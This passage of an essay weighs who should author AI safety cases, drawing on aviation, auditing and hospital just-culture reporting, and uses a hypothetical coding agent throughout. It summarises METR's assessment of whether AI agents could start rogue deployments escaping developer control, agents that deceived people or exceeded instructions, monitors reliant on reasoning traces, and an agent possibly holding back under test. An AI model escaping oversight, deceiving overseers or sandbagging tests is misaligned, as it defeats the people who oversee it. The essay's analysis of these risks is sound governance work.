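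Ladkin's question also keeps some force. Manufacturers' employees have approved aircraft for the FAA for many years, during which flying became much safer, and two crashes of one model show how delegation can fail, not that it usually does. But AI companies currently have weaker protection against such failures, since the reviewers of their safety cases are often the author's colleagues or outsiders the company has invited.

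### Four arrangements

A company or its regulator could respond to the objection by changing who writes the safety case or by adding a second document. The table compares four arrangements on the most important considerations.

| Who writes | Knowledge of the system | Incentives | Power to change the system | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | The most of anyone | Gains from release and believes in its own design | Full | Clear |
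| A contractor the developer pays | Whatever the developer shares | Wants to be hired again | None | The developer's, though it may hide behind the contractor |
| An independent assessor | Depends on access | No direct gain from release, but may need the company's cooperation | None, unless a regulator gives it a veto | The assessor answers for its findings, and the developer for the risk |
| The developer, with an opposing argument from others | The developer's, plus whatever the opponents can see | The two sides pull in opposite directions | Full | Clear |

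Hiring a contractor to write the safety case does the least good. The contractor did not design the system and so has less reason to believe in it, but the developer chooses and pays the contractor and can hire someone else next time. ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* reports that contractors in Boeing's delegated unit felt that scrutiny of their jobs depended on positive reports. This is weak evidence, since it is one sentence in a news story and those contractors were checking Boeing's work, not writing its arguments. Still, the incentive is easy to understand. Using a contractor reduces bias slightly, but the company loses the knowledge its own staff would have brought to the case and what they would have learned by writing it.

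An independent assessor is a more serious alternative, and since May 2026 there has been a substantial example in AI.

### An assessor as author: METR's Frontier Risk Report

*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, examines whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using inside their own companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The report covers the period from 16 February to 16 March, and METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically. It is a risk assessment and not a safety case, since METR was not trying to justify anyone's decision to use a model.

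Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning that the models write out before they answer. Each also gave METR private information about what its models could do, how staff used them and how the company monitored them. METR then wrote a confidential report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report within those limits. They could comment on a draft a week before publication, but METR did not need their approval to publish. METR describes this as an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit some reports for approval.

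METR organised its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. For means, it ran its own benchmarks and set the agents open-ended challenges. For motive, it examined incidents in which agents had deceived people or exceeded their instructions, including some that the companies had reported to it privately. For opportunity, it studied the companies' monitoring and security. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR adds that the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, and that it could conclude this without the caveats it had needed in earlier projects.

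An assessor with good access can therefore reach definite conclusions, including unwelcome ones. METR found that the four companies' agents plausibly had the motive and opportunity to escape their developers' control on a small scale. It could determine the models' capabilities largely by testing them itself.

METR depended more on the companies for everything else. Its confidence in monitoring rests partly on the models' written reasoning being a reasonably accurate guide to what they are doing, and a company could undermine that by training the reasoning to look good. METR relied on the companies' statements that they had not done this intentionally, and on its own experiments. In a separate project that an Anthropic employee started, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring directly. METR lists no equivalent project for the other companies.

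Readers of the public report know less than METR does. A company could withdraw at any point before approving the use of its private information, and METR would not announce it, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company began and withdrew. The companies could also remove or anonymise information about themselves. METR promised to say where it judged a removal highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it said that nothing important to those conclusions was missing except in the places it marked. METR acknowledges that readers have to trust its judgement on this.

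METR also acknowledges that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. AI companies also give METR access to models and free computing credits. METR depends on these companies to invite it back, much as a contractor depends on a client for the next fee. Its conflict is much weaker than a developer's because it has no product to launch, and a legal right of access for assessors would weaken it further.

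METR avoided drawing attention to comparisons between the companies, which limits how its results can be used. If one of the four companies wanted to give a new agent the same access as its engineers, METR's conclusions about the industry during one month would be useful background, but they could not show that this agent was safe in that role. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so its reassurance would soon be out of date, and it had no power to change any company's systems. Someone inside the company would still have to write an argument for that decision and keep it up to date, and could use METR's findings to test it.

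### A safety case with an opponent

In the remaining arrangement, the developer writes the safety case and other people argue against it. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends that companies and regulators review safety cases alongside "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous. For the coding agent, the developer would argue that nothing harmful can get past the two checks, and its opponents would describe the most plausible ways something could.

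This makes Leveson's hostile analyst a permanent role. The opponents did not design the agent, so they have less reason to assume that it works, and they have no reason to want the launch if their pay does not depend on it. The developer still contributes its knowledge, can fix the problems the opponents find, and remains responsible for the risk. The opponents need access to the agent, or they will have to base their objections on guesses about it. Barrett and colleagues faced this difficulty when they built counter-cases against Google DeepMind's argument.

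Feakins and colleagues are sceptical. They point out that Clymer and colleagues cover risk cases only briefly, although the *International AI Safety Report* has since cited the recommendation. The UK Ministry of Defence and other authorities have considered risk cases and rejected them. The people who first proposed risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them.

That history is weaker evidence against risk cases than it may appear. If a risk case replaced the safety case, nobody would have to argue that the system was safe, and a weak attempt to show danger could be mistaken for evidence of safety. If both were required, the developer would still have to argue that the system was safe. The Ministry's rejection of a replacement is therefore only weak evidence against requiring both, though there is no good evidence that requiring both works either. The complaint about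 missing detail is harder to answer. Someone has to decide who writes the risk case, who pays for it, what its writers may see, and what happens if neither side is convincing.

The comparison with a trial is misleading about the burden of proof. In a criminal court, the defendant goes free if the prosecution fails to prove its case. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, so the developer should lose if both arguments are weak. For example, the coding agent's opponents might suspect that it behaved well because it recognised the test environment. They may be unable to prove this, but they shouldn't have to if the suspicion is credible and the developer cannot answer it.

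Opponents have biases too, since people whose job is to argue that a system is dangerous will tend to exaggerate. If they raise fifty objections and only three matter, a busy executive may miss the three. The decision-maker needs enough technical knowledge to recognize the objections that matter, or advisers who have that knowledge and do not report to the team that built the system. The dissent report in OpenAI's guidelines for training runs is a modest way of having someone argue the opposing case. A colleague writes it, so it protects better against confirmation bias than against conflict of interest. An outside opponent would protect better against conflict of interest but would take longer to learn the system, so a company might want both for a major release.

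None of this helps if the decision-maker can ignore the opposing argument. The FAA's technical experts objected to parts of Boeing's work, and their managers overruled them. The expert panel recommended requiring FAA managers to consult the team overseeing Boeing before deciding a disputed regulatory question, and in September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations. An AI company could similarly require whoever approves a release to first meet the people who wrote the risk case and answer their main objections in writing.

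## Whether the author should be the organisation or named employees

A company that writes its own safety case has to decide whose names go on it. Barrett and colleagues want only the company's name on a case that supports a decision to deploy a model. Their reasons concern how people take criticism and who makes the decision.

### Criticism and responsibility

Barrett and colleagues want a reviewer to try as hard as possible to break the safety case, and they expect this to be uncomfortable for both sides even in a company that encourages criticism. They don't explain how leaving employees' names off would help, but the reason is presumably that readers take criticism of a signed document as criticism of the people who signed it. A reviewer may therefore soften the wording, and a signatory whose reputation is at stake has a reason to defend a weak step instead of conceding it.

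The most damaging finding a reviewer could make about the coding agent's case is that the 500 test attempts show almost nothing, because the agent may have recognised the test. If the case belongs to the company, the reviewer can write that the company's evidence does not support its claim. But if two engineers signed it, the reviewer has to say publicly that two potential future colleagues spent months on an uninformative test.

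This is plausible, but Barrett and colleagues offer no evidence for it, and removing the names helps less than it appears to. People inside a company usually know who drafted the case, so anonymity does little for the colleague who has to write the dissent report that OpenAI's training guidelines call for. Criticising a company can be awkward too. Barrett and colleagues worried that publishing their review might discourage developers from sharing safety cases, so they took care to be constructive and described the gaps they found as typical of the field, not unique to Google DeepMind. Many academic journals instead hide the reviewer's name from the author. A company could do the same, but readers then couldn't judge whether the reviewer was qualified or independent.

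The argument about responsibility is stronger. The engineers who draft the safety case can neither release the agent nor stop its release. If the agent later caused a disaster, journalists would find the engineers' names on the safety case, but might not find the name of the chief executive who approved the agent. A safety case also contains promises. For example, the claim that the agent cannot get around its checks will stay true for six months only if the company controls the agent's permissions for that long. The engineers cannot promise this on the company's behalf, and they may leave before then.

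Neither argument applies to ordinary research, where authors sign their work and expect criticism. Barrett and colleagues signed their own review and listed who did each part. Their recommendation covers only safety cases that companies use to make deployment decisions, and it can be hard to tell which ones are used that way.

### What AI companies have done

Google DeepMind's scheming safety case appeared as a research paper by Mary Phuong and eight colleagues. Barrett and colleagues, who reviewed it, could not tell whether DeepMind had used it in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or meant it only as exploratory research. Listing nine individual authors is normal for research, but if the paper justified the deployment, the company should have been the author. Phuong did help the reviewers by clarifying the main claim before they started, so a company that removes its employees' names should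 at least tell reviewers whom to ask.

Anthropic has tried both approaches. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act against human interests in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report as practice for future obligations, and named its four authors and two internal reviewers. The internal review team and METR took part in several rounds of revision and saw evidence that the public did not. Both endorsed the conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, though they doubted some of the arguments and evidence. The authors substantially revised their account of how the models might cause harm, but said they did not accept every criticism. The work also led Anthropic to change how it trains models.

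Named authors can evidently take criticism from named reviewers and act on it, but the pilot can't show whether the reviewers would have been harsher if the report had been unsigned.

By February 2026, Anthropic had dropped individual names from the title page. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 lists only the company there, as does its *Risk Report* (2026), the first under its new policy to cover the company's activities as a whole. The *Risk Report* uses "we" throughout. In August, a further report raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) presented this as Anthropic's judgement, which is how Barrett and colleagues would want readers to take it.

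The July 2026 version of Anthropic's scaling policy sets out who within the company is responsible for each risk report. The company's experts draft the report, and other employees and usually trusted outsiders comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do about its models. They send the report, the internal comments and their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the Trust don't normally have to approve the report, but they must if Anthropic's decision depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

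The public can therefore identify the people who approve a report by their positions, but not the people who drafted it. The procedure does not require either approver to sign the published version, and the policy's governance rules set no penalty for approving a bad report.

METR reviewed one part of the unsigned February report and was blunter than it had been about the signed pilot. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This fits Barrett and colleagues' argument, but it could have other explanations. The two reviews concerned different risks and different models, and the reasoning in the later report may have been weaker.

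### Reasons to name people

The most serious objection to organisational authorship is that when many people share responsibility, no individual may end up responsible. Suppose one of Anthropic's risk reports were badly wrong. The experts could say they only drafted it, and the commenters could say they only advised. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could each point to the other, or to the experts they relied on, and the board could say it was only informed. Each reply would be partly true. The company would still be responsible, but its shareholders would bear most of any fine.

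Regulated industries often deal with this by making a particular person answerable. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports personally. After the loss of the Nimrod, Haddon-Cave's inquiry criticised individuals by name. OpenAI's guidelines already hold the senior leader of a training run accountable for it, and this responsibility should reportedly also count in the leader's performance reviews.

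Asking employees to sign also lets an engineer who worked on the coding-agent case refuse if they think its conclusion is wrong, and the company may then have to explain the missing name. If the case carries only the company's name, the company can overrule the engineer without any outsider noticing.

Researchers also deserve credit. Many move between companies, universities and non-profit organisations, and future employers judge them partly by their publications. If researchers get no public credit for safety cases, good ones may prefer to work on something else. Names also help readers judge whether the writers had the right expertise, which matters because the field has no formal competency requirements for safety work.

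### Evidence from auditors' signatures

Auditing offers some evidence on whether putting a person's name on a document makes them more careful. When an audit firm checks a company's accounts, one of the firm's partners, called the engagement partner, leads the work. In several countries, only the firm used to sign the audit report, but now the partner signs it too.

Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, studied UK companies before and after the signature requirement was adopted, and compared them with similar companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe. One of their several indirect measures of audit quality was abnormal accruals, which are profits from unusually large accounting adjustments rather than cash received and can be a sign that managers have manipulated the figures. Abnormal accruals fell after the requirement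 was adopted. Companies also became less likely to reach an earnings threshold, and reaching one can also suggest manipulation. Audit fees rose significantly.

One explanation is that partners who felt more accountable had their teams do more work. Cooley's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report* quotes Carcello and Li citing earlier research that found accountability leads auditors to make more effort. The higher fees fit this explanation, but partners may also have charged more for taking a personal risk. Britain also introduced the rule at around the time of the 2008 financial crisis, which gave auditors other reasons to be cautious. Comparing British companies with foreign ones only partly corrects for this, because the crisis affected countries differently.

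Other studies are less encouraging. *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) examined the Netherlands before and after it adopted a similar rule, using Britain, which did not adopt the rule at the same time, for comparison. It found no substantial change on several measures of audit quality. Its statistical tests suggested that any effect was too small to matter economically, although they cannot prove that signatures have no effect.

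*Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts’ Information* (2017) compares British companies with French, German and Dutch ones that already had signed audit reports. After Britain began requiring audit partners to sign, the number of financial analysts following British companies rose relative to the others. This suggests analysts found the companies' accounts more useful, but it doesn't show that the audits improved.

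The United States chose to have audit firms disclose the partner's name instead of requiring the partner's signature. A later American study, *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, describes the earlier theory and evidence from other countries as mixed.

Australia has required the partner's name since the 1970s, and a study there shows a different benefit, which is that researchers can find patterns in partners' decisions. According to CPA Practice Advisor (2017), partners who relied heavily on fees from clients linked to one another had an estimated probability of about 3.3 per cent of publicly doubting that a company would survive, compared with 7.3 per cent for partners without that reliance. The researchers took this as strong support for identifying partners. But these partners were already identified, so disclosure had not prevented the pattern.

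These studies apply only partly to AI. Auditors review accounts that the company writes, so the results offer little evidence on whether to name the engineers who draft a safety case. They are more relevant to naming the lead outside reviewer, or the executive who approves the release. An engineer who drafts a safety case may lack the authority of an engagement partner, who directs the audit and can insist on a critical opinion.

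Researchers can also take measurements from a great many audits. Nobody could repeat the British study on AI safety cases, because companies have published only a handful and the disasters they are meant to prevent are rare. At most, the audit evidence suggests that a signature from someone with authority may lead to more careful work at a higher cost, and that the effect may be small or absent. Cooley also quotes an objection, close to Barrett and colleagues' point about responsibility, that naming the partner could make the report look like the partner's work rather than the firm's.

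### A compromise for the coding agent

The arguments against naming individuals apply mainly to the engineers who draft the safety case, while those in favour apply mainly to the person who decides to act on it. The coding-agent company could therefore put its own name on the document, have its chief executive sign a statement accepting the risk, and keep an internal record of who contributed what.

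If the company is the author, an outside testing firm can criticise the safety case without attacking particular engineers, and the company is bound by the promises in it. But lawyers or marketing staff could tone down a warning, and engineers would have less reason to object because their names wouldn't be on the result. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by committing the company to share the full version of each risk report with at least 200 employees, who can complain if the public version misleads.

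The chief executive's statement should name the specific risk they are accepting. In this example, it would say that the agent may have recognised the test environment and held back, and that the chief executive has read the reviewers' objections and approves the release anyway. If the agent did hold back, the chief executive cannot later claim not to have been warned. The head of safety should not sign unless they can stop the release, because they would be taking the blame for someone else's decision.

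A chief executive can sign a safety case without understanding its argument, and someone who signs on trust may be no more careful than before. Requiring a signature could even make things worse, because an executive who will be held personally responsible has a reason to press the safety team for a reassuring document and to resist reopening the case once it is signed. OpenAI's use of performance reviews carries a similar risk if leaders come to think that fewer recorded incidents will earn them a better review. The board could reduce this risk by judging executives not only on how many problems came to light, but also on whether they answered objections and responded properly to problems.

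The statement would also do little about changes after release, such as the new tool that created a way around the checks in the third month. The case should therefore identify the head of engineering, by position, as responsible for withdrawing access when a claim stops being true. Otherwise nobody is responsible for keeping the case up to date, since the chief executive answers only for the original decision.

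The internal record would show who designed the 500 attempts, who audited the permissions and who wrote each part of the argument. It should also show whether each of them agrees with the top claim. An engineer who can no longer publicly refuse to sign could then at least record a disagreement where the reviewers and the chief executive will see it. If the audit missed a route because the auditor used an outdated list, the company could quickly find out why and check the auditor's other work.

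The company could also use the record to find someone to blame. Contributors will be honest in it only if they trust the company to follow a just culture, which protects people who make honest mistakes but not those who are reckless. An internal record also gives contributors no public credit. To give them credit, the company could let its engineers publish their test methods as signed research papers, which the unsigned safety case could cite as evidence.

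## What "no-blame" means, and where blame still belongs

Barrett and colleagues never define "no-blame", but they probably don't mean that a company should protect an engineer who faked a test result as fully as one who mistyped a setting, as a literal reading would require. They list "blame-free reporting" among the marks of a good safety culture, along with competent staff, learning from incidents and a commitment to safety over delivery. That wording covers how people are treated when they report something, but not what a company may do about the conduct itself, which specialists in aviation and medicine have argued about for decades.

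### What each promise covers

Unlike a no-blame culture, a just culture still allows punishment for recklessness or deliberate harm. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who helped bring the idea from aviation to American hospitals, wrote in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001) that he knew of no organisation, even among those that called themselves blame-free, that would not discipline an employee for recklessness about other people's safety. If he is right, "no-blame" usually means a just culture with unstated exceptions, which staff learn about only when a manager applies one.

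Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher who did much to popularise the term "psychological safety", uses it to mean a team's shared belief that its members can take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a senior colleague. A generous written policy does not guarantee this belief, so staff may still be frightened.

In a confidential scheme, the recipient knows the reporter's name but keeps it secret, and so can go back with questions. In an anonymous scheme, nobody knows the name. Legal immunity is a promise by the state not to prosecute or penalise someone. A company cannot grant immunity, but it can promise not to dismiss people.

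### Drawing the line

Every just culture needs a way to separate honest mistakes from conduct that deserves punishment. James Reason, a British psychologist whose work in the 1990s shaped many later schemes, recommended a substitution test. The people judging a mistake consider whether someone with similar training and experience, knowing only what the person knew at the time, might well have made it too. If so, there is little point in punishing the individual, because the next person in the job could easily do the same. The test guards against hindsight, but it compares conduct with what is normal, so if a whole team takes the same shortcut, every member passes.

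In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), Marx distinguishes three kinds of behaviour by the choice behind them. Human error is inadvertent, like drifting over the speed limit without noticing. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut that people have convinced themselves is acceptable. Recklessness is a choice to put others in harm's way, like driving drunk. Marx wants managers to fix the systems that produce errors, coach people out of risky shortcuts, and punish recklessness whether or not it causes harm.

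Marx's earlier examples from blood transfusion show why he sets harm aside. A hospital worker who had drawn a patient's blood wanted to turn off the bright lights that were annoying her, so she broke a rule and labelled the tubes at the nurses' station instead of the bedside. Another patient's tube got mixed in, and her patient had a moderately severe reaction to the wrong blood. In another example, a technologist who disliked her supervisor skipped a required second check and forged a colleague's initials. The blood happened to be right and nobody was hurt, but Marx considers the technologist far more culpable than the first worker.

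Many organisations would have treated the two the other way round. Marx describes a Texas hospital that gave nurses penalty points for medication errors, including 5 if the patient was unharmed and 70 if the patient died. A nurse with more than 55 points could lose their job. He estimates that a well-meaning nurse whose mistake killed someone would score in the 80s or 90s, while a drunk nurse who did no harm might score between 10 and 20.

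Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, thinks schemes like these overlook the most important question, which is who draws the line between blameless and culpable acts, more than where the line is. In *Just culture*, Dekker (2008) argues that culpability is a judgement somebody makes afterwards, not a property of the act that investigators can discover. The usual questions also depend on judgement. People often have to adapt procedures to get the work done, and calling an adaptation a knowing violation assumes that the rule was right. Definitions of negligence rely on words like "reasonable" and "prudent", which someone has to interpret.

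Dekker describes a surgeon who moved from Britain to New Zealand, where three patients died during or soon after his operations. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter. One could also describe the deaths as a failure to check the skills of surgeons arriving from abroad, or as the result of a hospital assigning him medical students as assistants instead of regular junior staff. Each description leads to a different remedy, and only the manslaughter charge leads to punishment.

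The person who decides what counts as blameworthy may also have something to gain. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Sidney Dekker, MA, MSc, PhD* (2013), Dekker cites research in American hospitals that found doctors typically considered the outcomes of just-culture procedures fair and nurses typically did not. He wants people from different levels of the hierarchy to share the decision, so that a panel judging a surgeon would include an operating-theatre nurse.

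His argument is strongest for shortcuts, where reasonable people disagree about how much risk someone should have seen, and weaker for forgery. A forged signature may have many causes, but it is hard to imagine a fair panel calling it an honest mistake. Marx's categories are still useful to such a panel, provided its members understand that they must make the decision themselves. Marx himself accepts that the boundary moves. He says a hospital can declare it reckless to skip a safety check, but if it then ignores offenders, skipping the check soon becomes normal again.

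### How American aviation collects reports

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others have sent more than two million reports to an American scheme since 1976, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. The FAA, the aviation regulator, pays for most of the scheme, but NASA runs it. The FAA started a reporting programme in April 1975 but decided within months that it would learn more if the reports went to NASA, which could keep the reporters' names from the regulator.

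The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains the procedure. Suppose a pilot accidentally descends below the altitude a controller assigned. The pilot reports this to NASA on a form with a strip for the pilot's name and contact details. NASA staff first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, they forward it with the name still attached. Reports of crimes go to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA.

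For any other report, NASA can use the strip to contact the pilot with questions. It then stamps the strip with the date, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. Staff also delete any other details that could identify the people involved, so the report is confidential at first and then becomes anonymous. If it reveals an urgent hazard, NASA removes the names and promptly alerts the FAA and others. NASA does not let its analysts work for the FAA or the airlines.

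The FAA promises not to ask for the report or use it as evidence against anyone. It may still hear about the descent from the controller, and can then formally find that the pilot broke the rules. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
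- the pilot sent NASA the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

The stamped strip proves that the pilot met the deadline. If the pilot broke a rule on purpose, the FAA still will not use the report, but it can impose the full penalty if it learns of the violation another way.

An AI company could copy parts of this, especially the separation between the people who receive reports and the people who can punish. Anonymity would be harder. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but if three engineers worked on an evaluation, a description of what went wrong will usually reveal who reported it. The company also needs those details to repeat the test. Its engineers would have to rely mainly on a promise that nobody will punish them, so the promise has to be credible.

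### The European rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) directly governs how aviation employers behave. It defines a just culture as one that does not punish people for actions "commensurate with their experience and training" but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and people who design or build aircraft must report significant safety risks within 72 hours of becoming aware of them, normally to their employer. The employer then has 72 hours to inform the authorities, and must analyse what happened and correct it.

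As adopted in 2014, the regulation restricts access to names within the company and keeps them out of national databases. Employers may not penalise the writer of a report, or anyone it mentions, because of what it contains. Protecting the people mentioned matters for a safety case because an engineer may hesitate to report a fault in a colleague's test if the colleague will suffer for it. Each company must write its own just-culture rules after consulting staff representatives, and each country must name a body to which employees can complain if their employer breaks the rules.

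The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. People who deliberately fail to report what they were obliged to report should also lose it. National criminal law still applies. Dekker criticised an earlier European directive because it required states not to prosecute reporters except for gross negligence, but left those states' courts to decide what gross negligence was. The 2014 regulation that replaced the directive left much of this difficulty in place.

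### Denmark's experiment

These promises can strongly affect what people report. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of its incident reports. Denmark's Civil Aviation Administration (2007) says that by 1998 it was receiving half as many reports as in 1996.

In 2001, Parliament made reporting compulsory, barred the authority from disclosing reports, and barred prosecutors from using a report against the person who filed it. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, anyone who breaches the confidentiality of a report commits an offence.

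The new system started that August. ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to the United Nations' aviation agency, gives the early results. Reports about flight operations rose by more than 75 per cent. The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, and about 24 per cent of them, or nearly 870, concerned air traffic control. The paper describes these as a type of occurrence that people had not reported before, but it gives no earlier count from which to calculate a percentage increase. The reports revealed many situations in which an aircraft or vehicle might have strayed onto a runway in use, and the authority and the companies involved took action.

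Denmark changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the protection and how much from making reports compulsory. The earlier fall is better evidence of what protection does, because the main change reported at the time was the loss of confidentiality. Dekker cites a similar case in which incident reports fell by 50 per cent after prosecutors charged air traffic controllers over a near miss. These figures show that people stop reporting when they expect it to hurt them, which is what a company writing a safety case most needs to know. They don't show whether flying became safer or more dangerous.

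### Why more reports can be good news

A rise in reported errors does not necessarily mean that staff have become careless. In a study published in 1996, Edmondson examined eight units in two teaching hospitals, where investigators had counted medication errors over about six months. She also surveyed the staff about their leaders and how well they worked together. She expected the better teams to make fewer errors, but the units with better leadership and closer working relationships had higher recorded error rates.

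A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, then observed the units and interviewed their staff. In some units people talked openly about mistakes, and in others they feared punishment. The most likely explanation was that the open units concealed fewer errors, rather than making more. The investigators had relied partly on staff to report errors, so fear could lower the count.

Edmondson studied only eight units and could not measure how many errors each one made, so the study does not prove that good leadership increases reporting. But it does show why a raw count of reports can mislead. The number of reports is the number of errors multiplied by the share that people report. If an AI company's engineers make 20 per cent fewer errors but become twice as likely to report each one, reports will rise by 60 per cent.

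The company can find out which is happening by checking a random sample of its evaluations. If an audit finds ten faults and the engineers had already reported eight, reporting works well, but if they had reported only one, a low count of reports is a bad sign. The kind of report is also informative. Marx says staff typically report faulty equipment first, then one another's errors, then their own, and only later the rules they knowingly broke. An engineer who volunteers that they skipped a required check probably works somewhere with high trust.

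### Whether no-blame excuses carelessness

By 2009 some leaders of the patient-safety movement thought protection from blame had gone too far. *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety* (Wachter and Pronovost, 2009) called for penalties for clinicians who repeatedly ignore reasonable safety rules. Robert Wachter, a hospital doctor, explained why in *Physician Accountability for Violation of Safety Rules* (The Health Care Blog, 2009). At most American hospitals, he wrote, staff cleaned their hands only 30 to 70 per cent of the times they should have, and hospitals blamed the system even where they had put a gel dispenser every few feet. Wachter's own hospital would suspend him if he failed to sign his paperwork but would do nothing if he went five years without cleaning his hands.

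Wachter and Pronovost accepted that well-meaning clinicians make most errors and that punishing them does no good, but they regarded "no blame" as a tool that suits only some problems. They also warned that if doctors never punished colleagues, regulators and legislators would conclude that the profession was protecting itself and would step in.

Wachter later put the problem to Dekker in the PSNet interview. Dekker replied that he would consider punishment only as a last resort, once he was completely convinced that nothing in the system could explain the behaviour. He argued that managers who can punish staff find it easy to stop looking for problems such as excessive workload. Wachter asked whether this would make it too easy for a doctor to refuse to follow a rule because the system was imperfect. Dekker agreed that this attitude was nonsense, but wanted to know why medical training had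 produced it.

Dekker is right that a manager should look for a cause before looking for a culprit. Yet no system is ever perfect, so his condition for punishment might never be met, and patients could be harmed in the meantime. Wachter and Pronovost have the better argument where a rule is well established, easy to follow and clearly beneficial, and someone keeps ignoring it after a warning. They limited their proposal to "mature" safety practices for this reason. Few practices in AI evaluation are mature. Engineers still disagree about how to draw out a model's full abilities, so it would be unfair to punish someone for choosing a method that later turned out to be weak. Accurately recording a test's settings is much simpler, and a company could reasonably insist on it now.

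### One wrong setting, three explanations

Suppose the engineer who ran the 500 attempts on the coding agent later notices a mistake in the settings. The settings allowed the agent only 20 actions per attempt, but in service it will have no limit. Getting something harmful past the two checks might take hundreds of small steps, so the agent would probably have failed the test even if it had the ability to do this in service. The 500 catches are therefore very weak evidence that the agent lacks that ability.

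There are three possible explanations. The engineer may have copied an old settings file, forgotten to change one line, and reported the mistake after noticing it. Or the engineer may have skipped a check that company rules required, in which a colleague compares the settings with those in service, and reported this along with the mistake. The check took a day, and the team had skipped it for months. In the worst case, the engineer told nobody and altered the log to show the correct settings, and a colleague found out a month later.

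| | Slip | Common shortcut | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason's substitution test | A colleague could easily have missed the line | Most colleagues skipped the check | Few colleagues would alter a log |
| Marx's category | Human error | At-risk behaviour | Recklessness or deliberate wrongdoing |
| What the company should fix | Software that lets a test start with the wrong limit | A check so slow that people avoid it, and managers who ignored this | Any pressure that made the truth seem dangerous |
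| Response to the engineer | Thanks, and no penalty | Coaching, and no penalty | Discipline, even if the agent turns out to be safe |

In all three versions the company has to withdraw the evidence and repeat the test, even if it protects the engineer from blame. It can also give the engineer more training or a different task, which Marx does not count as punishment if the purpose is to prevent another error.

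The shortcut is the hardest version to judge. Under rules like the FAA's, the engineer would not qualify for a waiver, because they skipped the check deliberately. European employers would probably have to protect them, though someone could argue that any knowing breach is "wilful". Protection is the better policy here. Marx reports that one American airline found that more than half of its maintenance mishaps involved a knowing breach of company policy, mostly because the breach had become normal. If the AI company punishes the first engineer who admits to skipping the check, the others will say they always run it, and the company will not learn that months of results are unreliable. Once the company has made the check quicker and told everyone why it matters, it can treat further breaches more severely.

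Dekker's question applies here too. The executive in charge of the launch should not decide whether an act was a slip, recklessness or concealment. They might call a slip reckless to explain a delay, or call concealment a slip to avoid one. As at Boeing, staff will not trust a process run by people who control their careers. A small panel could decide instead, made up of an evaluation engineer from another team, someone from the safety team and someone with no stake in the launch date.

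In the concealed version, the original mistake may have been as innocent as the slip, but the engineer deserves blame for hiding it. If a manager had made it clear that bad news would end careers, the manager deserves blame too, perhaps more than the engineer. The substitution test could mislead a panel in such a company, because most colleagues might also have hidden the mistake. Their likely behavior would be a reason to investigate the managers, but it would not make altering a log acceptable.

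The company also needs a rule for an engineer who hides a mistake and then confesses. The engineer would have no reason to report promptly if a late confession brought full protection, and no reason to confess at all if it brought full punishment. One airline policy that Marx praises treats a failure to report as grounds for discipline, but lets the company consider how far the person met their duty to report. A similar rule would give the engineer a reason to come forward before the release.

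### What silence is worth in a safety case

Whether a safety case is sound depends on unreported faults as well as reported results. The company's claim that it knows of no problem with its tests is reassuring only if its staff would have reported one.

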